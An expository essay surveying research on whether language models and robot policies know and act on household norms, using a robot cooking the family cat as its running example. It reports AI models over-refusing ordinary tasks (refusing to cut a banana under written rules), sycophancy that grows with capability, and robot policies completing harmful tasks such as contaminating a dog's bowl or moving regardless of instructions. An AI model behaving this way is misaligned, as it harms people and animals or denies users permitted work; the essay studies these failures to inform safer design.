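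Researchers began building such tests before chatbots were common. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset that tests whether models recognise moral considerations in everyday scenarios. A year later, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model made to answer moral questions. According to *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), Delphi's developers combined five large collections of judgements about particular situations into a "commonsense norm bank".

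*Speciesist bias in AI* also describes an experiment on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model without Delphi's special training. The researchers showed it sample answers about what parrots, donkeys, elephants and sheep are good for, then asked about other animals. GPT-3 answered that cats are good for sleeping, purring, being cute and being evil. For pigs, it listed pork, bacon, ham and sausages. BERT, an older Google model, made a similar distinction. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) reports that BERT filled a gap in sentences about chickens, pigs and turkeys with the word "slaughtered".

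These answers required only shallow knowledge, because a model could produce them from the words that usually appear near "cat" and "pig". But a robot that associated cats with purring and pigs with sausages would still know more than the robot in Russell's story.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

The most detailed comparison between models and individual people is *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). It combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The scenarios include bringing a dog to a family dinner, but none involves eating a dog.

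In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked four language models to estimate the average American rating of every scenario. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its answers. They measured how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings were from the group's average.

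GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model, was closer to the average than any of the 555 people. People could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates, which made little difference.

| Model | People it beat, with decimals | People it beat, whole numbers | Average error, with decimals | Average error, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
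| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The comparison favors the models because they were predicting the average rating, while the people were giving their own opinions. Someone who knew exactly what other Americans think of kissing in cinemas, but personally disliked it, would honestly rate it low and seem inaccurate. The study's figures imply that individual ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so honest disagreement could account for much of the people's measured error.

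Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard rather than their own taste. This is plausible for belching in church but less so for flirting in a bar. They accept that a better test would also ask people to predict the average rating. Their result shows that a model predicts the group's view better than one person's opinion does. That is still impressive, and predicting the group's view is roughly what a robot needs to do when it serves strangers.

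People rated waving to a friend in one's own room 7.7 on average, while GPT-4.5 predicted 3.0, possibly because the norm is so obvious that hardly anyone has written it down. The other three models came within about a point of the human average. Three of the four models underestimated the rating for reading in church. The researchers suspect that participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private distraction.

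All four models rated mumbling at the movies much worse than people did. Mumbling usually sounds rude, but during a film it is the considerate way to speak. All four also rated kissing there higher than people did, perhaps because kissing in cinemas is more common in fiction than in real life.

The models also tended to make mistakes in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. This matters to a manufacturer that plans to use one model to check another. When two models' errors are equally large, averaging their answers reduces the typical error by about 29% if the errors are uncorrelated, but by only about 11% if their correlation is 0.6.

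For a household robot, rare large errors matter more than the average error. An error of 0.7 on this scale might make a robot slightly too formal with guests, while an error of 4.7 could make it scold a guest for waving. The results are good evidence that models learn unwritten norms from text, but the scenarios leave out killing, property and most of what happens in a kitchen, so they do not directly test the norm against cooking pets.

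### Recognising what is wrong in a scene

A robot also has to apply norms to what its cameras show. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests semantic safety, meaning avoiding harm that depends on what objects and people are, as opposed to avoiding collisions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of keeping a soft toy off a hot stove and not serving peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy.

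Staging thousands of household accidents would be dangerous, so the researchers used software to invent them. They began with harmless images from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, suggested an addition that would make each scene risky, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator added it. Gemini then wrote several contexts for each new picture, each with some instructions that would turn out well and some that would turn out badly. For example, using the chainsaw on a table leg might be sensible for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the table. People then voted on which instructions were undesirable.

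This method covers far more situations than anyone could photograph, but many of the resulting questions are too easy because a model can often identify a bad instruction, such as one to swing a chainsaw around, without using the picture. The researchers therefore collected 59 more scenes by hand in which the answer depends on the image, with instructions such as "Place finger under this". They also made written questions from American hospital injury records and from dilemmas in science fiction.

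The paper's headline figure, 84.3% agreement with people, measures how Gemini 1.5 Pro performed with a written set of rules, though it is easy to misread as a measure of what the model knows. The researchers gave the model a "constitution" of 128 rules, nearly 300,000 characters long, which software had written from the invented scenes and then amended ten times. With these rules, the model agreed with people 87.7% of the time under normal conditions. Agreement fell to 80.9% when the researchers told it to reverse its ideas of good and bad while still obeying the constitution. The headline figure is the average of the two results.

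Without any constitution, the model scored 83.6% under normal conditions, compared with about 50% for guessing. This score is a better guide to what the model had already learned from training than the 84.3%, which was the best result among 339 constitutions and so was probably partly due to luck. The 83.6% may still slightly understate the model's knowledge, because the question it answered without a constitution was more ambiguous.

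Written rules also caused mistakes. In a live demonstration, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a person's hand, citing a rule against harming living things. It cited the same rule when it objected to cutting an egg, and it refused to cut a banana on the grounds that it was fragile. A robot with these rules would leave the cat alone, but it would also refuse some ordinary cooking tasks. Sermanet and colleagues point out that some people do object to eating eggs, so the objection to cutting the egg is a moral judgement on which people differ, but the refusal to cut the banana is harder to defend.

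Video is more difficult for models. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could spot a robot's unsafe actions in 438 simulated or computer-generated videos. The scenes take place in six parts of a home, none of them the kitchen. For each video, the researchers marked when the danger became visible, when it was too late to prevent the harm and when the harm occurred.

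Claude Opus 4.1 reported a hazard in 93.6% of the videos, but only 25% of its warnings came in the window between the first visible sign of danger and the harm. In about two-thirds of the videos, it gave a warning before any danger was visible. GPT-5.1 detected 75.1% of hazards, and 44% of its warnings came in that window. InternVL3.5-8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, had the highest detection rate, 97%, and 38% of its warnings came in that window.

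Every video contains a hazard, so a program that always raised the alarm would detect every hazard. The models' timing is therefore more informative than their detection rate, and it is poor. The models may still have the relevant norms, since Pu and colleagues found that they often overlooked an important object or misjudged when something happened. A robot could have learned that pets are not food and still fail to detect a pet asleep in a roasting tin.

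### Dogs, cats and pigs

Tests about animals come closest to Russell's story. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models objected or refused 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. The exceptions came from a Claude model that sometimes explained how to process a dolphin.

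When the animal was a pig, a cow or a chicken, the models approved or did not object in an average of 59% of their continuations. They also used more euphemisms, and they justified violence in 19% of their answers about these animals, compared with 0.6% of their answers about the other animals. Unlike the other models, Gemini 1.5 Pro also objected to most of the prompts about farm animals.

This looks like Western convention. A principle based on suffering or intelligence would treat pigs and dogs more alike, unless it included a further claim about how they differ. But the same researchers found less conventional answers in other tests. They asked seven models to imagine two sinking boats, one carrying a dog and the other a pig, with time to save only one. The models nearly always answered that they could not decide, whereas adults and children in an earlier study preferred the dog.

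Another set of questions concerned a human and a chimpanzee who both needed the only dose of a medicine. When the two were equally intelligent, no model showed a preference. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five of the seven models chose the chimpanzee. People favoured the human in both cases.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental capacity than to species, but there are other explanations. The questions drew attention to intelligence, which may have encouraged the models to consider it, and the original surveys were probably in their training data. Models trained to avoid controversy could also choose "can't decide" for that reason. Together, the results suggest that models have learned the convention and can also apply a principle, and that the form of the question affects which one appears in their answers.

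The convention that pets are not food protects a family's cat better than a rule based on intelligence would. A robot that treated all animals of similar intelligence alike would have to either refuse to cook pork or be willing to cook the dog. Most families who eat meat want neither and expect the robot to distinguish pets from livestock, even though many philosophers would find that distinction hard to justify.

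The refusals are weaker evidence than the 95% suggests. Developers train chatbots to avoid describing cruelty, and a model might refuse to continue "Killing a cat" for that reason, without judging whether cats are food. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) addresses this weakness in its own test of reasoning about animal welfare, which has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, city planning and fictional species. A model that refuses to discuss them scores poorly.

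A larger part of the 2025 study used 1,003 first-person remarks, such as one praising the durability of buffalo-hide boots. The researchers left out cats and dogs because they wanted the remarks to reflect common Western attitudes to less protected animals. On average, 17 models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist, or discriminating against animals because of their species, but called only 34% morally wrong.

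Jotautaitė and colleagues regard this gap as a moral failing in the models. It is closer to a success for someone who wants a robot to predict what an ordinary household will accept, because most households have no moral objection to leather boots, though they may be mistaken.

The models condemned remarks about rabbits, which some families keep as pets and others eat, more often than remarks about any other animal. They condemned 69% of the remarks about rabbits but only 27% of those about sheep. Part of the difference may come from the uses the remarks describe, since the models condemned using animals for fur more often than for meat. Neither figure measures whether a model can distinguish a pet rabbit from one raised for food.

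### Whether more capable models know more

If better models also know more about norms, a capable robot built on one would probably know that pets are not food. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether more capable models also score better on many measures of AI safety. They worried that companies could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

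They first gave each model a single capability score, based on twelve tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results of each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weights that made the weighted sum of the results vary most between models. A model's capability score is the sum of *a*<sub>*j*</sub>*z*<sub>*j*</sub> over all twelve tests, where *z*<sub>*j*</sub> is its rescaled result on test *j* and *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight for that test. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in test results among the 26 chat models.

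They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. With *n* models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6*D*/(*n*<sup>3</sup> − *n*), where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models are identical except that the top two are swapped, *D* is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

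| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
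| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

On every test, a higher score means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation for ETHICS is about as high as the one between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams. Knowledge of everyday morality seems to have improved along with nearly everything else the models learned.

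With only 26 models, the true correlation for ETHICS could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9, and the range should be even wider because some of the models are closely related. The comparison is also slightly circular because one of the twelve capability tests, MMLU, includes moral questions based on ETHICS. These questions are a small part of one test, so they probably explain little of the result.

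Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference may be between knowing about ethics and being inclined to behave well, though they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each case. The sycophancy result is the most relevant to a kitchen, because a capable model may know that pets are not food and still agree with a child who insists that this family eats them. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes MANTA, a newer test of something similar, which checks whether a model mentions an animal's welfare without being asked and whether it keeps its position through three rounds of scripted pressure.

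Later results are more mixed. In the 2025 study of attitudes to animals, more capable models were not consistently better at recognising speciesist remarks or more likely to condemn them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30% of the remarks, while its successors, 3.7 and 4, condemned 19% and 21%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models know less about people, since a model can understand an attitude without sharing it.

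In the study of everyday manners, GPT-5 had a larger average error than the older GPT-4.5, but its estimates followed the pattern of human ratings slightly more closely, accounting for 91% of the variation in the average human ratings compared with 89% for GPT-4.5. Both results are possible because a model that rated every act exactly one point too high would match the pattern perfectly and still have an average error of one point.

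This evidence supports only a limited version of the argument about the competent cook. The capability score measures performance on written tests, and both that score and the ETHICS result come from models trained on huge amounts of text. The correlation suggests that a model good at medicine and mathematics will probably know that families love their pets. We can infer very little from it about a robot policy that learned to sauté shrimp from 20 demonstrations.

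### Matching words or understanding the norm

A sceptic could accept these scores and still object that the models have only learned which words go together, and some evidence supports this. Their low rating of mumbling at the movies seems to come from the word's usual associations, not from reasoning about a cinema. *Speciesist bias in AI* also examined GloVe, a much simpler system that represents words by the words that tend to appear near them. GloVe placed farm animals closer to words such as "ugly" and "hate", and cats and dogs closer to "cute" and "love". A system can therefore roughly separate pets from livestock using word associations alone, without understanding what a family is.

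But simple associations with single words cannot explain everything the larger models do. Running is more acceptable in a park than in church, and a model that relied only on the word "run" would give both the same rating. A slightly better method would use one number for each behaviour and one for each situation, 52 in all, and add the relevant pair. It could capture that church is strict and that shouting is rude, but not that praying aloud suits a church better than a bar while swearing suits a bar better than a church. A model's success on combinations like these is better evidence of understanding than its overall score.

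Value understanding requires only correct predictions, so the objection is about whether models predict correctly in new cases. A model that depends on familiar wording should fail when the same situation is reworded, or when a small change in wording describes a different situation.

*Assert, don't describe* (2026) describes a test in which a model chooses between two answers that share most of their vocabulary about animals. One answer supports the animal's welfare, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. Because the wording is so similar, familiarity with the vocabulary does little to help a model choose. The test measures the model's own position, though, so a model could predict public opinion well and still choose the answer the test's designers consider wrong.

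The ASIMOV benchmark uses a related method to make its injury questions harder. A language model was asked to add a fact to each question that should reverse the correct answer. A model taking the test that has only memorized the usual advice would tend to repeat it even when the new fact makes it wrong.

A kitchen test could do the same by giving a robot two nearly identical descriptions of a rabbit in the fridge. In one, the parent bought it from the butcher that morning. In the other, it was the children's pet, which died overnight, and the parent put it there until they could bury it. A robot that understands the norm should cook the first and leave the second alone. It should also be willing to serve catfish and hot dogs despite their names, and recognise a pet when the request mentions only "the four kilos of lean meat on the sofa". An invented animal would be a harder test, because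 no recipe or pet-care website could supply the answer.

Testing across cultures is another way to check what a model knows about norms, because people in different cultures can judge the same words differently. The study of everyday manners used only American ratings, and the remarks about animals were deliberately Western and in English, so neither can show whether a model would be as accurate elsewhere. A good test would describe different communities to the model and check whether its predictions vary with their actual answers.

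National averages may also be too crude, since even neighbouring groups in Philadelphia disagreed about eating a dead pet dog. A household robot has to predict how one family would judge an action, and that family may have told the robot very little about themselves.

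## What happens to this knowledge when a model is trained to move a robot

A model that can predict how a family would feel about eating its cat still needs a way to control a robot arm before it can cook. Developers usually provide this by training a vision-language model further on recorded robot movements, which turns it into a robot policy called a vision-language-action model (VLA). They hope that what the model learned from text and pictures will carry over to how it moves the arm. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that much of it does not, at least in the policies that outside researchers can download and test.

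### From answering questions to moving an arm

The recordings come from people who steer a robot by remote control while it does a task. Each one contains an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the yellow plate", the camera images, and the movements the person chose. A language model produces words, so developers also need a way for it to produce movements. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods. One divides the range of possible movements into small steps and gives each step a code from the model's existing vocabulary, usually one the model rarely uses. The other attaches a small new network that turns the model's internal signals directly into movements.

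The policy is then trained to imitate the recorded movements. Let π(*a* | *o*, *x*) be the probability that the policy gives to movement *a* when the cameras show *o* and the instruction is *x*. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log π(*a* | *o*, *x*) over all the recorded movements. This average is small when the policy gives a high probability to what the person did.

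The formula has no term for whether anyone should have carried out the instruction. Suppose every situation has a label *v*, which is 1 if the task is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. People seldom record themselves making a robot do something terrible, so *v* is 1 throughout the recordings. A policy that checks *v* before moving can then make exactly the same predictions, and receive the same penalty, as one that ignores it, so imitation training doesn't favor checking. If the finished robot does check, that behavior must have survived from the original model.

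The recordings also lack examples of a robot doing nothing. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that each recording starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed it. Some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still. The policy therefore learns to respond to every input with a movement.

### What the new training overwrites

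Robot recordings differ greatly from the text and pictures from which the original model learned about the world. When developers let training adjust every number in the network, the numbers shift to suit the recordings, and the model can lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hancock and colleagues measured it by asking policies ordinary written questions about images, and then tried to prevent it with a method they call VLM2VLA.

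The method includes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the network's original numbers and adds a small correction. A network stores most of its numbers in large tables, or matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. Training changes only *B* and *A*. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of width 16 has 128,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

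A small correction is enough only if the new task resembles what the model already does, so Hancock and colleagues rewrote the recorded movements as ordinary language, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". Their policy first names the next subtask, then roughly describes the motion it needs, then writes out the distances.

The table compares scores before and after robot training for their policy and for OpenVLA, an earlier one that uses rare codes for movements.

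| Test | Prismatic, before | OpenVLA, after | Gemma 3, before | VLM2VLA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | 42.5 | 0 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 54.6 | 0 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 30.8 | 0 | 50.6 | 43.3 |
| University subjects (MMMU) | 35.0 | 26.3 | 46.0 | 42.7 |

VLM2VLA kept over 85% of its original model's performance. OpenVLA scored zero on tests including a multiple-choice one about diagrams, where guessing would have earned more. The policy has evidently stopped giving usable answers, but some of the knowledge might still be in the network.

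A more common remedy is co-training, which mixes ordinary text and images into the robot training, but it doesn't always work. Physical Intelligence, whose π0.7 policy peels vegetables, also built a co-trained policy called π0.5, which scored only 10.0 on reading text in photographs and 2.7 on everyday scenes.

Hancock and colleagues also tested whether the robot used this knowledge when it moved. They instructed it to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a *Pokémon* character who does not appear in the robot recordings. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials. A second version, which differed only in writing its digits as rare codes, did about as well on the written tests but succeeded in only 30% of trials with the arm. Thirty trials give only a rough estimate of that gap, but the comparison suggests that a policy can retain a fact and give it in a written answer, yet use it poorly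 when choosing where to reach.

VLM2VLA is also far from being able to cook. It took a median of 6.1 seconds to produce each batch of movements, and it could not tip a pan because it cannot rotate its gripper. None of these tests involved a norm.

### The same movement in a safe and an unsafe scene

A robot that fails to hand a knife to a baby may have recognised the danger or may simply have dropped the knife. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this ambiguity with pairs of simulated scenes that require nearly the same movement. In one pair, for example, the robot is told to put a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a cooktop in the other. A robot that manages the tray has shown that it can make the movement, so its behaviour at the cooktop provides some evidence about its judgement.

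The collection contains 51 hazardous scenarios involving food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, electricity and injury to people or other vulnerable beings. The main experiment used ten pairs, including one in which the robot contaminates a dog's bowl. Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations, all from safe scenes, and compared early versions of each policy with the finished one.

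The early versions could do very little in either kind of scene, but success rose in both as training continued. One unsafe task was to put something harmful, such as medication or a battery, into a drinking glass. π0, an older policy from Physical Intelligence, went from never completing this task early in training to completing it in 34% of attempts by the end, even though its training included no unsafe instructions.

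The success rate alone understates the danger, because a robot may complete nearly all of a harmful task and then drop the object. The researchers therefore also recorded when a robot reached the point where harm was imminent, such as holding the contaminant over the dog's bowl. These are the averages for the finished policies over the ten pairs.

| Policy | Completed safe tasks | Completed unsafe tasks | Reached the point of imminent harm |
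|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The most skilful policy was also the most dangerous, and the policies rank in the same order in every column. Four policies are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect the opposite pattern if greater skill came with better judgement.

The unsafe rates are slightly lower than the safe ones, but on most tasks this probably doesn't reflect hesitation. With the dog's bowl, π0 completed the unsafe version less often than the safe one (29% against 36%) but reached the critical point more often (72% against 65%). The clearest exception is the task of putting an egg in a microwave, where π0 reached the critical point in 11% of unsafe attempts, compared with 35% of safe ones. It is unclear from these figures whether that difference reflects caution or trouble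 handling an egg.

The researchers repeated the test with π0 on a real robot arm, using a disconnected power strip, an unlit cigarette and a soft mannequin in place of the baby. Across five kinds of task, the robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. In the tasks with the baby, it completed 89% of the safe ones and 82% of the unsafe ones.

The researchers then used software to generate examples of refusal and mixed them in equal numbers with the safe demonstrations. In each example, the robot receives an unsafe instruction, begins to approach, and returns to its resting position before anything irreversible happens. Unsafe completions on the real arm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, or two in 500 trials, while safe completions stayed about the same at 47.4%.

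This is an impressive result for a fairly easy change, and it supports LeCun's view that competent designers can build safeguards in. But the refusal examples had the same scenario structure as the tests, so the result shows that a policy can learn particular hazards, not that it has acquired a general sense of what people would mind. In simulation, π0 still completed 4% of the unsafe tasks. Most of the remaining errors occurred where the safe and unsafe scenes looked alike and required the same movement, but differed in the role an object or person played.

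A rabbit from the butcher and the children's dead pet would be such a pair. Refusal training might teach a robot to avoid anything that looks like a live cat, which would be enough to protect the cat in Russell's story. It would be less reliable for an animal that could be food or a pet depending on where it came from.

### Whether the knowledge was there to begin with

One explanation for these results is that the policies never learned about the hazards. Chen and colleagues tested a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge that could stop the robot. It recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, 93% of dangers to people and other vulnerable beings, and about three-quarters of food and chemical hazards. It missed every threat to property, and let the robot throw away valuables on the grounds that this harmed nobody.

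The researchers suggest that vision-language models have some knowledge of safety, and that robot training suppresses it, bypasses it or fails to connect it to the arm's movements. The judge is only indirect evidence for this, because none of the four policies was built from it. It is also much larger than the model inside π0, and a smaller model might have had less of this knowledge before robot training.

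In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) examined the same family of models before and after robot training. They gave the robot policy π0.5 ordinary tasks in a simulated kitchen, each with a reason attached. Some reasons were harmless and others were malicious, such as making a dog sick. The policy completed 97.1% of the tasks with harmless reasons and between 95.4% and 96.6% of those with malicious ones, depending on how openly the request stated the harm.

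They also trained a simple classifier to tell malicious requests from harmless ones using the network's internal signals. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random malicious request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier was almost perfect on PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 was built. After robot training, the score fell by 0.20 for requests that implied the harm, but by just 0.03 for requests that stated it.

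This is the most direct evidence that robot training weakens such knowledge, but it is not conclusive. A classifier that only counted words also did almost perfectly, so the signal in PaliGemma may have been mostly vocabulary. The knowledge may also have survived in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect. The policy also ignored openly stated malice that the classifier could still detect very well, so lost knowledge can't fully explain its behavior.

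Karne and Balaji also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT. It completed 19 of 20 tasks when the instruction gave no reason, and none of 560 when it gave one, whether the reason was malicious or harmless. It failed because its training instructions had never included a sentence giving a reason. Someone who tested only malicious requests might have concluded that the robot was refusing them.

### Robots that start without an instruction

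A policy that cannot hold back from a bad instruction may also be unable to hold back when it has no instruction. Jang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with six policies in a simulated kitchen with ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, turning on the stove and putting a bowl on a plate. They ran each policy from 200 starting positions with an empty instruction. The robot counted as staying still only if it completed no task, touched nothing and kept its arm within 5 centimetres of where it began.

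Every policy moved in every episode. Five of the six completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes, with π0.5 at the top. The sixth, a small policy called SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of episodes, but its gripper touched the stove in nearly every episode. Most of the policies responded similarly to the instructions "do something" and "xxx".

The instruction did affect which task the robots did. The researchers gave two versions of GR00T N1.7, a policy from the chip company NVIDIA, the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, and the robots completed the new task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. But when the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", the same two policies still completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes.

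In the result closest to Russell's kitchen example, one of the GR00T policies carried out a different task in 63.5% of episodes when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene. Russell's robot reasons its way to a substitute, whereas the GR00T policy fell back on movements it had practised, which did not include cooking an animal.

The researchers tried three remedies. The first, adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, stopped none of the six policies and reduced SmolVLA's success on genuine instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. The second was a program that compared the policy's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked for five policies, but with π0.5 it let through a third of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of genuine instructions.

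The third remedy was further training in which 15% of the instructions were empty, vague or random, and the correct response to those was to stay still. Across three separate training runs, the policies never completed a task when given such an instruction, though in two of the runs the arm often drifted. When the instruction named a missing object, all three policies still completed some task in 66–70% of episodes, so they had learned to recognise empty, vague or random instructions but not clear ones that they couldn't carry out.

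These experiments took place in one simulated kitchen, with no real robots and no dangerous tasks. An owner could prevent some of the problem by disconnecting the arm whenever nobody has given a command. But Jang and colleagues observe that the robot's safety then depends on whoever or whatever supplies the commands.

### Instructions that the policy represents but does not follow

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an instruction inside the network. They took scenes in which a policy had learned to pick up one object, then asked it for another that was also visible and within reach. In simulation, four policies went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the old object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

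Yet a simple classifier could almost perfectly identify the requested object from the internal signals of both policies. In one example, the researchers changed the request from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce. The network represented the change, but its attention stayed on the tomato sauce in the image, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce.

The classifier's success is less surprising than it sounds, because it worked on the part of the network that processes the instruction, and the instruction contains the object's name. The result shows that the word was still available after training, which requires much less than understanding what the user wanted. The researchers found that the instruction contributed less to the movements than the images or the robot's own position. By their measure, its share in the real-world tests was 9.7% for π0.5 and 13.5% for GR00T. They do not claim to have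 found the cause of the failure.

These results seem to conflict with the previous experiment, in which GR00T followed a changed instruction more than nine times out of ten. The training data probably explains the difference. In the kitchen with ten tasks, the same scene could lead to any of them, so the policy had to use the words to predict the right movement. In the scenes where it failed, each arrangement of objects always came with the same task, so a policy could predict the movement *a* from the image *o* alone and do just as well in training without using the instruction *x*.

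The same reasoning applies to norms. A policy learns to respond to something when the recorded movements depend on it. If a cat had appeared in half of the recorded dinners and the cook had stepped around it every time, the policy would have had some basis for treating cats differently from chickens. Recordings from a laboratory kitchen with no pets in it don't provide that basis, however much text about pets the original model was trained on.

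### Larger models and a planner above the arm

Defenders of learned value understanding can fairly reply that these are small policies with narrow training. π0.5 has roughly 3 billion parameters, SmolVLA's language component has half a billion, and the researchers mostly tested versions tuned to a few dozen simulated tasks. Karne and Balaji acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of robot training in general from the effect of that final tuning. A manufacturer with millions of varied recordings, including refusals, might get much better results. The experiments show what imitation does when nobody plans for safety, but they don't establish that VLAs can't learn to be safe.

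Another reply is that a household robot need not rely on the VLA for judgement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system with two models. A vision-language model talks to the user, plans the task and checks whether each step has succeeded. It sends short instructions to a VLA, which moves the robot. If the user asks the robot to pack for a trip to London, the vision-language model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the VLA to pack the rain jacket.

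This arrangement avoids much of the forgetting problem because nobody has to retrain the upper model to produce movements, so its knowledge about pets can stay mostly intact. The VLA in this system also writes a short description of each movement before making it, which improved its progress on tasks with several steps. As in VLM2VLA, words connect the model's knowledge to the arm. But the published descriptions are phrases like "pick up the yellow tennis ball", and a policy could describe its next movement perfectly without evaluating whether it should make it.

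Google DeepMind says that the upper model reasons explicitly about safety, but the evidence for its judgement comes largely from questions and answers. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on the previous generation, describes how developers trained the reasoning model on safety questions from the ASIMOV data and measured how often its answers agreed with people's. The model did about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model. This suggests that preparing a model to reason about robots need not damage its knowledge of norms, but the test did not measure how a robot arm behaves around a cat in a kitchen.

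Some experiments on physical robots support layered designs. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a filter restricted a robot arm based on the meaning of the scene. The filter set different limits when the arm carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge, and it prevented the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, a different system enforced boundaries when they were correct, and its failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place.

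A filter of this kind can still miss a connection that a person would notice. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that moves a lamp without touching anything else, but the lamp's cord is caught in the handle of a glass pitcher and pulls it off the table. In the family's kitchen, a planner with good value understanding would never issue the instruction "put the cat in the pan", but it might issue "put the meat from the counter in the pan" while the cat was asleep where the meat usually lies. If the VLA reached for the usual place, as the policies did with the tomato sauce, the planner would have to detect the mistake before the arm reached the cat, so checking whether the step had succeeded afterwards would be too late.

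## Whether models act on the norms they can state

A planner that directs a robot's arm could still write a plan that involves cooking the cat, for one of three reasons. In a failure of knowledge, the planner would approve the plan even if asked about it directly. In a failure of attention, it would answer correctly if asked, but the question never comes up during planning. In a failure of objective, as with the indifferent robot, the planner registers that the family would object but gives more weight to something else.

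In the earlier sum, a failure of knowledge is a low *p* and a failure of objective is a low *w*. In a failure of attention, the robot has a good *p* but leaves it out of the sum.

Researchers can partly separate failures of knowledge, attention and objective by asking a model about an action and then reminding it of the relevant fact. If the model judges the action correctly in isolation but still includes it in a plan, it has the knowledge. If the reminder then fixes the plan, the model probably overlooked the fact. If the model acknowledges the problem and continues anyway, the cause is its objective. The method is imperfect because a reminder to be careful also reveals what the user wants, which may change what the model favours as well as what it notices.

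### Hazards in a simulated home

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models both kinds of test in *CAPSafe*. For the judging test, they described a home and one action, and asked whether the action was safe. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is safe only when the burner is cold. Half of the 1,000 questions were about safe actions.

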